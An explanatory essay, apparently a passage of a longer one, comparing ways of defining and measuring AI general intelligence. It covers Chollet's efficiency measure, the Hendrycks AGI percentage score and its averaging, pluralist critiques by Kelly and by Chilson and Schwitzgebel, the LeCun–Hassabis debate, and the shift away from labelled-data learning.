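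*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses intelligence as a single number, the speed at which a system acquires skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs to do so. Suppose that systems P and Q start with the same knowledge and learn a card game and a navigation puzzle of equal difficulty. P gains 3 points of skill per hour of practice at the card game and 1 at the puzzle. Q gains 1 at the card game and 2 at the puzzle. P's average is 2 and Q's is 1.5, so P counts as more intelligent. Adding two more navigation puzzles with the same results reverses the ranking, because Q's average becomes 1.75 and P's becomes 1.5.

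Chollet would not regard that reversal as a flaw, because he held that intelligence is always relative to a scope, or range of tasks, and that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". He explicitly rejected Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. He compared intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so it makes sense to call someone fit, but even the fittest person would be helpless on Venus or in interstellar space.

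François Chollet gave evidence that human thinking is specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb a computer can follow. They navigate well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. Chollet therefore proposed comparing machines with people on tasks that people can do. The tasks should require only the knowledge humans are born with, such as that objects persist, that some things act with goals, and how to count small collections. His ARC puzzles, which many laboratories now use to test their models, follow this plan.

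*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) places both Chollet's work and Legg and Hutter's on the "realist" side of AI research, which treats intelligence as one universal capacity. The description suits Legg and Hutter, but it suits Chollet less well because his number ranks systems only within a scope that someone has chosen.

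The two definitions also differ on whether efficiency matters. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. Their formula measures what an agent achieves, regardless of how much training it had beforehand. A system that reached expert level in a hundred fields after reading most of the internet could therefore score high on their measure and low on Chollet's. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a middle position, accepting efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubting that the everyday notion can be reduced to it.

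### A percentage score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its tasks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of statistical studies of mental tests. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and those into narrower ones. The score covers ten broad abilities, with up to 10 points for each, so a system that matches the adult in all of them gets 100 per cent. The paper gives scores for two OpenAI models.

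| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both columns add up to the published totals. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every row, so it ranks at least as high under any weights, but the size of its lead depends on the weights. If memory storage counted for 30 per cent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-4 would total 21 instead of 27, and GPT-5 would total 44 instead of 57.

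The theory of human abilities doesn't supply the weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the score with fixing its ten areas in advance, so that a developer can't pass by picking the areas where a system does well, but it treats the weighting as a separate choice made later for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the abilities equally to prioritise breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. Oddly, their choice makes planning worth 1 point, the same as the speed and accuracy with which a system moves a mouse pointer. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory for its own score of generality but gives half the total to sensory and motor skill, so a system with full marks for every kind of reasoning and none for sensory and motor skill gets 50 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave motor skills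 out.

A system that scores 100 per cent has matched the well-educated adult in every ability on the list, whatever weights are chosen. The score is therefore easiest to interpret at 100 per cent and harder to interpret below that. It also can't go any higher. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, so neither it nor a later model can earn more there, however far it surpasses educated adults. The score can measure how much of the human profile a system covers, but not how far the system exceeds the human level.

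### Arithmetic and geometric means

Adding up points lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) gives the example of a system that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on memory storage. The system gets 9 points towards AGI for its speed, though it can't retain anything new from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar criticism of their own total. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the sum.

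Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing how the ability scores are averaged. Hendrycks and colleagues use an arithmetic mean, adding the ten percentage scores and dividing by ten. A geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so one very low score pulls down the whole result.

Suppose one system scores 80 per cent in nine abilities and 1 per cent in the tenth, while another scores 60 per cent in all ten. The uneven system has the higher arithmetic mean, 72.1 to 60, but the balanced system has the higher geometric mean, 60 to 51.6. The geometric mean also rises more when a very weak ability improves. If the uneven system's weakest ability improves from 1 to 10 per cent, its arithmetic mean rises by less than a point, to 73, while its geometric mean rises by more than 13 points, to 65.

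The geometric mean is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean would be the same as GPT-4's. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number and, working from an earlier arithmetic total of 58, reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5. That figure depends on which number replaces the zero. With the scores in the table above, one ten-thousandth of a per cent gives a geometric mean of about 15, and one millionth of a per cent gives about 10. If GPT-5 earned one point out of 10 for memory storage, its geometric mean would jump to about 49, while its arithmetic mean would go from 57 to 58.

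Fourati's preferred score averages over a range of means, from the arithmetic mean through the geometric to the still stricter harmonic mean. On this score, GPT-4 gets 7 per cent and GPT-5 gets 24 per cent. The score is less erratic than the geometric mean alone, but he had to choose where the range begins and ends.

The right mean depends on how well one ability can substitute for another, which varies by task. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers compensate for a model's missing long-term memory by giving it very long texts to work from, such as an entire codebase. For an hour-long task, this may work well enough that the zero for long-term memory hardly matters. But they argue that it fails for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. A strict mean describes the system better for those tasks.

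### Generality instead of intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes that researchers stop trying to measure intelligence and instead measure generality, meaning how broadly and reliably a system performs. The paper rejects the ideas that a hidden quantity called intelligence explains success on tests and that a fixed set of tasks can represent it. In its example, a robot built for handball and badminton fails at polo. The paper also reports that language models which do better on ARC puzzles are not always the ones people prefer in LMArena, a public comparison of chatbots. This is limited evidence against intelligence as a quantity, since people may prefer an answer for its tone or length.

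They define generality as a system's expected performance on tasks drawn from a distribution Q, which states how likely each task is. This avoids any claim about what produces the performance, but Q still determines how much each task counts, as the weights do in the other measures. In the earlier example, agent Y leads agent X by 0.42 to 0.36 if environment 1 is drawn four times out of five, but X leads by 0.84 to 0.18 if environment 2 is drawn that often. If Q were proportional to Legg and Hutter's weights, the result would be universal intelligence multiplied by a constant. The advantage of Q is that its users have to state it openly.

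Dhar and colleagues recognise that two systems can have the same average although one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty, look at how success falls as difficulty rises, and calculate how widely a system's successes spread across the difficulty scale. They call the inverse of this spread "a direct measure of generality". Taken alone, the measure can give a system a lower score for solving more tasks. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a spread of 0.29 and a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 10 has a spread of 9.1 and a generality of about 0.11. The measure therefore needs a second number for the level of performance, and then it no longer puts all systems in one order.

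Measuring intelligence with one number requires a scale of difficulty that is the same for every system. Dhar and colleagues define a task's difficulty by the resources it requires, but these differ between kinds of mind. A person finds it harder to multiply two ten-digit numbers than to recognise a friend's face, whereas a calculator can multiply the numbers easily but cannot recognise faces at all.

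## The case that intelligence has many dimensions

Pluralists about intelligence think that every mind has its own mix of strengths and weaknesses, and that no single quantity underlies them. They think most minds resemble a calculator, which can multiply ten-digit numbers but cannot recognise a face. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made this case to a general audience in his 2017 essay in The Technium. People at his talks kept asking him whether AIs would become so much smarter than humans that humans would go extinct. He identified five assumptions behind this scenario and answered each with a counter-claim.

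| Assumption | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept |
| Engineers will build AIs with a general-purpose intelligence like that of people | People do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not have them either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials |
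| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most human problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly thought that technical people picture intelligence as loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end, which makes it easy to imagine the volume rising further. He instead compared a mind to a symphony, whose instruments differ in pitch, melody and tempo as well as loudness. He also compared the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which he replaced with a circular chart by David Hillis of the University of Texas. Life starts at the centre of the chart and every living species sits on the rim, so bacteria and cockroaches are as highly evolved as people. Like Hodos and Campbell's argument, this one is about descent rather than ability.

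Kelly's evidence about ability comes from animals and machines. He argued that if intelligence had one dimension, scientists should be able to rank the eight animals he named, including the squirrel, parrot, octopus and blue whale, but they have no evidence of such an order. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, and a search engine holds every word on six billion web pages. Kelly conceded that the animals might share some general intelligence that nobody has yet measured, which is a more cautious position than his counter-claim.

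He expected engineers to add to this variety. Early inventors studied flapping wings, but the aeroplane has a fixed wing and a propeller, a way of flying unknown in nature. He thought AI would likewise bring new ways of thinking. He listed possible minds, such as a slow one with a vast memory and one that could imagine a greater mind but not build it, and called them "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

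Kelly also looked for evidence that AI's abilities were doubling at regular intervals, and in 2017 he found none. Only the inputs, such as computing power, were growing exponentially. The inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil told him that AI advances by levels, each of which requires an exponential increase in computation and algorithmic complexity. In this view, intelligence doesn't grow exponentially, but it still rises along a single scale because the levels come in order.

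### Supersized machines

Kelly's step from "not a single dimension" to "meaningless" is the weakest part of his essay. On April Fools' Day of the same year, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which offers seven mock proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human being. They do not mention Kelly, but their second proof has the same form as his argument. They ask whether a machine reaches "human-level largeness" when it matches the average person's height, volume or weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Garfinkel and colleagues conclude that predictions of supersized machines are "not even wrong", because there are infinitely many such measures and the people making the predictions have not chosen one.

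Size has many measures, but a container ship is plainly larger than a person because it is greater in height, volume and weight. So it doesn't follow from size having many measures that "larger than a person" means nothing. The same inference is invalid for intelligence, and Kelly therefore needs more than the number of dimensions to show that "smarter than humans" means nothing.

The parody does not show that a machine could outdo people at every kind of thinking. Readers laugh because they have seen ships and cranes, which are far larger than people, but in 2017 no machine had a comparable lead over people in thought. The parody also does not address harder comparisons, though Garfinkel and colleagues allow in a footnote that lamp posts seem to exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". A fishing rod is longer than its owner but much lighter, so which is larger depends on whether length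 or weight matters. Pluralists can accept that a ship is larger than a person and reply that most comparisons between minds are like the one between the fishing rod and its owner.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a direct reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that all five of his counter-claims could be true and superintelligence could still exist, because it only has to outperform people, not be humanlike or unlimited. Playing centre field in baseball takes many skills, including running, throwing and hitting with power, yet every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than the post's author. Each of them is far better at every one of those skills, a relation called dominance, so the comparison doesn't require weighting the skills.

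One reader commented that everyone knows the component skills of a centre fielder and can measure them fairly objectively, but doubted that the same is true of intelligence. This is a good objection because dominance holds only for the tasks on the list, which gives a reason to distrust claims that a machine leads people in everything that matters. The claims still have meaning, because anyone who doubts them can name a task and test the machine on it.

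Kelly's second argument, if it worked, would make up for the shortcomings of the first. He holds that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines taken together beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. If the same is true of thinking, no machine will ever dominate people.

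But the trade-off is between general and specialised machines, and a general machine can lose to every specialist and still beat people. Suppose a general machine divides 100 units of computing power equally among ten tasks, a specialist puts all 100 into one task, and a person has the equivalent of 5 for each. The specialist wins its task by 100 to 10, but the general machine beats the person at all ten. The history of industrial machines is better evidence for Kelly, though customers who wanted cranes and trains seldom had a reason to pay for one machine that could do both jobs.

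### Orders and dimensions

The philosopher Vincent C. Müller made a related criticism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. In his reading, Kurzweil and Bostrom both appear to treat intelligence as one-dimensional and intelligent agents as forming a total order.

A person can believe that minds can be ranked on a single scale without believing that intelligence is a single ability. The decathlon ranks athletes in a total order by converting their results in ten events into points, though nobody thinks that sprinting and throwing the discus are one ability. The order is legitimate because the sport's governing body has published a points table and the athletes compete under it. No one has the authority to set such a table for minds, so a pluralist can admit that total orders of minds are easy to construct and still object that nothing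 makes one of them correct.

Müller's remark is only partly right about Bostrom, who draws a single axis but allows that his three kinds of superintelligence may have no definite order.

### The human level as a landmark

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a pluralist case that does not depend on Kelly's inference. They grant that a chess program is narrower than a person on almost any plausible measure. But they object to the idea of a human level that AI approaches, reaches and passes, calling that standard shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled.

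The standard for intelligence shifts because people revise it whenever a machine meets it. People once considered mastery of chess a summit of human intellect, but stopped when computers achieved it. The computer scientist John McCarthy is said to have complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on its Gemini models, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier, though they still can't learn from experience.

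A standard can change for good reasons, however. Many people expected that a machine that could beat the world chess champion could also do much else. Deep Blue beat him but could not, so they stopped treating chess as a sign of general ability. They had learned that a machine can have one celebrated ability without the others, a lesson pluralists would welcome.

The charge of vagueness rests on the Model X and Model Y argument that any formula for general intelligence has an equally plausible rival that gives a very different score. Vagueness alone does not invalidate a concept. "Tall" has no exact boundary, but a person of two metres is still tall. Rival formulas are a more serious problem because they may rank two systems in opposite orders, even when each formula gives a precise score.

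Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that using humans as the standard for general intelligence is unprincipled, and ask why apes should not be the standard instead. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at spelling. People learn language easily, but they reason poorly about abstract propositions, hold little in working memory, read and calculate slowly, and soon forget what they have learned. They also depend on a narrow range of environments, and nearly all their plans would fail in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust. On this argument, calling a language model unintelligent because it can do nothing in a desert without a power supply is as unfair as a dolphin faulting a human swimmer for having no sonar.

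The defence of a human standard is that people often have a reason to care about human tasks. An employer who wants to know whether software can replace an accountant should test it on accounting. This justifies using a human standard for the employer's question, but does not make it a measure of intelligence itself.

Their deeper objection is that general intelligence may not be one thing. Human vision requires very complex processing, as engineers found when they tried to copy it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to treat vision as part of the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. But leaving vision out would exclude much of what human brains do and much of what AI researchers have worked on. The same is true of grasping with five fingers, understanding speech and responding to emotions. A theorist can combine these abilities into one quantity, but could just as well combine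 them differently.

Critics of the single scale draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed in 1983 that people have several distinct intelligences, including linguistic, musical, spatial and bodily ones. He rejected the older view of the mind as an all-purpose information processor, and held that people are predisposed to some intellectual operations and not to others. Psychologists who study mental tests object that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, including tests of several abilities that Gardner separates. Some add that musical or bodily skill is better described as a talent than an intelligence.

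This objection weakens Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim about people, since they cite Gardner as saying that human intellectual skills correlate poorly. It weakens their claim about machines much less. The correlation was found in one species, whose members have similar brains and mostly similar upbringings, and only tests of machines can show whether machines have anything like it. Psychologists also disagree about what the human correlation means. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that some take g to be a real capacity, while others take it to be a useful summary of test scores with no single cause.

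### Strange intelligence

If the human level is a poor reference point, people need another way to describe AI systems that are very good at some tasks and very bad at others. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls them savant systems. Her forthcoming paper, "The Global Brain Argument", uses "strict AGI" to mean a machine that nobody could tell apart from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. A savant system exceeds that standard in at least one ability and falls short of it in others. Schneider puts chatbots in this class. Engineers would have to fix the chatbots' weaknesses and also "dumb down" their best skills before they could pass for human.

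Her practical worry is that people who expect a humanlike machine to arrive first, as a signal that superintelligence is near, may wait for a stage that never comes. This worry is reasonable even if intelligence is a single scale, because a machine as intelligent as people need not resemble them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept her category, but note that many autistic people object to the notion of savant syndrome, from which it takes its name. They use the term "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of minds that think as people do. "Familiar" here describes similarity, not achievement. A mind is outwardly familiar if it behaves as a person would, and inwardly familiar if it reaches its results by the same mechanisms as a person. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, measures only outward familiarity.

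They regard dogs as more familiar than octopuses in most respects, and AI as the strangest intelligence people have met. It has no evolutionary history and no body to feed, and its makers chose its goals. But familiarity has many dimensions as well. An octopus looks for food and mates and moves through the physical world, as people do, while a chatbot can discuss a divorce in fluent English. Which is stranger depends on the relative weight given to bodily life and language. Their objection that rankings of intelligence depend on the choice of weights therefore applies to rankings of strangeness too.

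They also predict that people will keep outperforming machines at some tasks as long as the two differ in architecture. The difference makes it likely that machines will lead by a wide margin on some tasks and a narrow one on others, but it is weaker evidence that people will stay ahead on any. A calculator works nothing like a brain, yet there is no kind of arithmetic that people do faster.

### Odd failures and high scores

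Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude from strange intelligence that neither a bizarre failure on one task nor an excellent result on one kind of test settles whether a system has general ability.

Their main example of a bizarre failure is the adversarial image. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that normally recognises such pictures will mislabel it. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that these programs had built a "Potemkin village" that works on ordinary pictures but is exposed as a fake by unusual ones. The AI critic Gary Marcus cited adversarial examples in calling deep learning superficial. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs responded consistently to features of the data that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone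 but which nobody counts as proof that people lack general intelligence.

They suspect that critics who emphasize such errors tacitly place intelligence on a single line, where one mistake that no human would make puts a machine far below the human level. They may be right about some critics, but the single-scale view does not imply that one mistake is enough to place a machine that low. A teacher can firmly believe in general ability without judging a pupil by one silly answer. Judging a machine by one mistake requires the much stronger assumption that every task measures intelligence perfectly.

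Their example for high scores is the IQ test, on which language models can already do better than the average person. A good score is informative in people because it goes along with other abilities. Someone who can name the capital of every country has usually learned a good deal of other geography, but a quiz machine that names them all may contain nothing except the list. Testers have to find out again what a good score goes along with when they test a new kind of system.

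The rule applies only to a single task or a few. Results on hundreds of varied tasks would be evidence for or against a system's general ability. One failure can also be decisive for a particular use. A self-driving car that occasionally fails to detect a lorry is unfit for the road, however intelligent it is in other ways.

### Realism and pluralism

Oldenburg and colleagues think such disagreements persist because researchers start from different conceptions of intelligence. Realists, in their terms, believe that one process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. They think there are many processes, each of which makes sense only in the surroundings where it developed, and that there is no common standard for comparing them.

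Desert ants illustrate the dispute. An ant leaves its nest, wanders across featureless ground and returns directly, because it keeps track of the distance and direction it has travelled. The same method would work badly in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal that steers by landmarks would do better. A realist replies that both animals solve one problem, finding a path under uncertainty, by different means. A pluralist answers that human observers impose the description "finding a path", and that the two animals face different problems because they are different agents in different surroundings.

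The realist has the stronger argument on this example. Whatever method the ant uses, an observer can measure how far from the nest it ends up, and can do the same for a person dropped in the same desert. But this would rank the two only at getting home in a desert. A forest would give another ranking, and the realist still has to say how much weight to give each environment.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that full pluralism also has a drawback. If intelligence means any way of thinking that works in its own surroundings, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists may do better to talk about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is and how innovative it is.

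Chilson and Schwitzgebel's version largely escapes this objection. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals and treat it as a matter of degree along very many dimensions. A thermostat has a little intelligence along one or two of them. On this view, we can still say that a person is more intelligent than a thermostat, or that a system has improved since last year at everything its developers tested. The objection applies to pluralists who reject every comparison between systems as a category error. Few people need to go that far to deny that all minds can be ranked on a single scale, and Oldenburg and colleagues themselves describe intermediate positions.

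They also argue that the two camps read the same evidence in opposite ways. In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues took GPT-4's competence in many fields as a sign that it was an early and incomplete AGI. Melanie Mitchell had warned in 2021 against treating success at narrow tasks as a first step towards general intelligence, and quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The two views do differ, but Mitchell was writing two years before GPT-4 came out, so she and Bubeck's group were not reading the same evidence. Some disagreements that look philosophical may shrink as the evidence accumulates.

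### Whether people are general intelligences

Both camps often take human beings as their example of general intelligence. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, argued publicly with another prominent AI researcher about whether people are general at all. LeCun had long disliked the term AGI. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in the Language Log post *AMI not AGI?*, he called it "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is quite specialised. On a podcast in December he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". He argued that people seem general to themselves only because the problems they can think of are the ones they can grasp, and "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine" (Fast Company, 2025).

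The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers LeCun's dispute with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and that a system with such an architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun had said that people "suck" at chess because they can't search through enough moves. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the 747.

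LeCun and three co-authors replied at length two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that they confused the two notions and say that people have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that a person, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They claim that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because programs that play far better are not hard to write.

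Simple arithmetic supports the critics' claim that people can learn only a sliver of what could be learned. Consider rules that assign a yes or no to each case described by 100 yes-or-no facts. There are 2^100 such cases, or about 10^30. Most of the possible rules follow no pattern, so learning one means memorising the answer for every case, which is far beyond any brain or computer. But if general intelligence requires the ability to learn every such rule, nothing that could ever exist has it, and the standard cannot distinguish people from thermostats.

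Hassabis's standard has the opposite defect, because a home computer from the 1980s would also count as general. With unlimited memory and time, it could run any program, including any program that learns. Kelly had made a similar point about the theory of universal computation in 2017, writing that all computers are equivalent if one ignores time and storage, but that no real computer has infinite amounts of either.

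People differ from calculators in something between these extremes, the range of tasks they can learn with the time and memory they actually have. Both sides accept that this range is impressive. Goldfeder and colleagues write that people have an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize" within the range of tasks for which they evolved. Hassabis calls the brain general because of that ability, while LeCun refuses to because so many tasks lie outside that range. Hassabis and LeCun were closer still on the state of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, each separately denied that large language models are a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" it.

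Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to give up AGI as a goal and pursue what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They expect specialised systems, combined where necessary, to work better than one generalist, and write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. Kelly relied on the same trade-off. But their goal still involves the comparison he called meaningless, because a system that met the definition could, after enough learning, surpass people at every task people can do.

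They propose to measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They have not yet defined which tasks are useful, but they mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria. Until someone chooses the criteria, their measure, like Chollet's, cannot rank two systems that learn different things quickly.

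## The claim that AI is narrow and tied to labelled data

Critics other than LeCun and his co-authors have long doubted that AI systems learn skills anything like the way people do. In the 2010s they argued that each system did one narrow task, and only because people had labelled thousands or millions of examples with the right answers. If that is all AI does, a better image classifier is no closer to general intelligence than a worse one, and progress in AI does not move it up the single scale. This criticism does not depend on intelligence having many dimensions, since someone could rank every animal and person on one scale and still deny that image classifiers are moving up it.

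### Learning from labelled examples

The critics had in mind supervised learning, the method behind most commercial AI of that decade. Developers collect inputs, such as photographs, and people attach the right answer, or label, to each. The developers then choose a function that turns an input into an answer using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the first answers are random too. A training program feeds in an example, measures how far the function's answer is from the label, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the developers test the function on labelled examples they had held back from training.

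Suppose the examples are children aged four to ten, each labelled with a height, and the function is a straight line. Training might produce the rule that height in centimetres is 78 plus 6 times age. The rule gives 120 centimetres for a seven-year-old, which is about right even if none of the examples was seven. For a forty-year-old it gives 318 centimetres. Training never corrected the line for adults because the data included none. A neural network with millions of parameters can fit far more complicated patterns, but training still corrects only the errors it makes on the examples.

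The best-known use of the method was the ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues paid online workers to label photographs. The competition used about 1.2 million of these photographs for training, sorted into 1,000 classes that included more than a hundred breeds of dog. In 2012 programs had to label 100,000 new images, and an answer counted as right if the correct class was among the program's five guesses. A neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton got 15.3 per cent wrong, against 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Later programs matched people on this test.

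Such a network can give only 1,000 answers, and it picks one of them even when none fits the object. It also does worse on objects it was trained to recognise when the pictures change. Benjamin Recht and colleagues reported in 2019 that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on new images collected by the same procedure as the old ones. In the same year Andrei Barbu and colleagues photographed household objects tipped over, at odd angles and in unexpected rooms, and found accuracy 40 to 45 per cent lower than on standard tests.

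### The critique of the 2010s

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of Baidu, told managers in a 2016 Harvard Business Review article that almost all recent progress in AI came from systems that take an input A and quickly produce a simple response B. For example, a system might take a loan application and predict whether the applicant will repay, or take an audio clip and produce a transcript. His rule of thumb was that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, engineers can probably automate it now or soon.

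A year earlier Ng had joked that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. But people might well overpopulate Mars one day, after many more steps beyond those they have already taken. Ng disputed how near the danger was, but his comparison left open whether AI was already developing towards it.

Gary Marcus made a more thorough case in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), which lists ten problems with the method. One is that it needs a lot of data. If you learn that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, you can immediately say whether you have any. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no way to learn from such a definition and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

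Besides adversarial images, Marcus used the video game Breakout to argue that deep learning is superficial. In the game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall. A DeepMind program had become famous for its play and seemed to have discovered that digging a tunnel through the wall is the best way to win. When other researchers moved the paddle slightly, a similar system could no longer play well. Marcus concluded that the system had no concept of a tunnel or a wall and had learned only what to do in particular situations.

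The Breakout program learned by trial and error from the game's score, without labelled data. Marcus was therefore describing two weaknesses that can occur separately. A new source of training data might remove the need for labels without making a system any better at handling a moved paddle.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, rejected the belief that a limited early success puts researchers on a continuous path to their goal. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus wrote in 2012 that climbing a hill is no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on. Mitchell's warning about the monkey and the moon comes from *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which lists belief in a continuum from narrow to general intelligence as the first of four fallacies. People had hailed systems including Deep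 Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps along that continuum. Mitchell thought the unexpected obstacle was common sense, the vast everyday knowledge that people use without noticing.

Dreyfus and Mitchell are right that success at a task is not, by itself, progress towards general intelligence, but this does not tell us whether a particular success will lead to broader abilities. Deep Blue's method of searching chess positions led to little outside games, whereas GPT-3 was an early member of a series whose later models could do far more. The difference is whether the ability carries over to tasks the developers had not prepared for, and researchers have to find that out for each kind of system.

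### Training without labels

Language models can learn from text that nobody has labelled, because the text itself supplies the right answers. A ten-word sentence yields nine training examples, since the model can be trained to predict each word after the first from the words before it. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and its error is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The error is 3 bits if p was 1/8 and 1 bit if p was 1/2. Training lowers the average error. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion words and fragments of words, which is about 250,000 times the number of training images in the ImageNet competition.

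Training a model to predict the next word still fits Ng's description, with the text so far as the input A and the next word as the response B. But his description did not account for how much a single response could require. Knowledge of grammar, geography, arithmetic and much else helps a model predict the next word in any text, so training on this one task builds many abilities.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, showed that GPT-3 could also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. After seeing some worked sums, the model got every two-digit addition right and about 80 per cent of three-digit ones. When told that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, it wrote a sentence about an excited little sister doing "crazy farduddles". That comes close to the schmister test that Marcus had set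 two years earlier. The method of adding is the same at any length, but the model got only about 9 per cent of five-digit additions right, a kind of failure that Marcus had also described.

Developers have since added reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer, or writes a program that must pass certain tests, and gets a reward if it succeeds. It doesn't need worked solutions to imitate. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason in this way. During this training, without worked solutions, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

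These methods refuted the claim that AI can do only tasks for which people have labelled many examples. Ng's one-second rule also failed, since an AIME problem takes a strong student many minutes. But a model trained on thousands of mathematics problems may still need new problems to be of the same kind, so Marcus's objection about the moved paddle remains open.

### What people still prepare

Training still takes a good deal of human work. To turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions, OpenAI employed about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own. Long Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these rankings to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. The rankings are effectively labels, but there were only tens of thousands of them, and they mostly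 taught the model how to use abilities it had acquired from unlabelled text.

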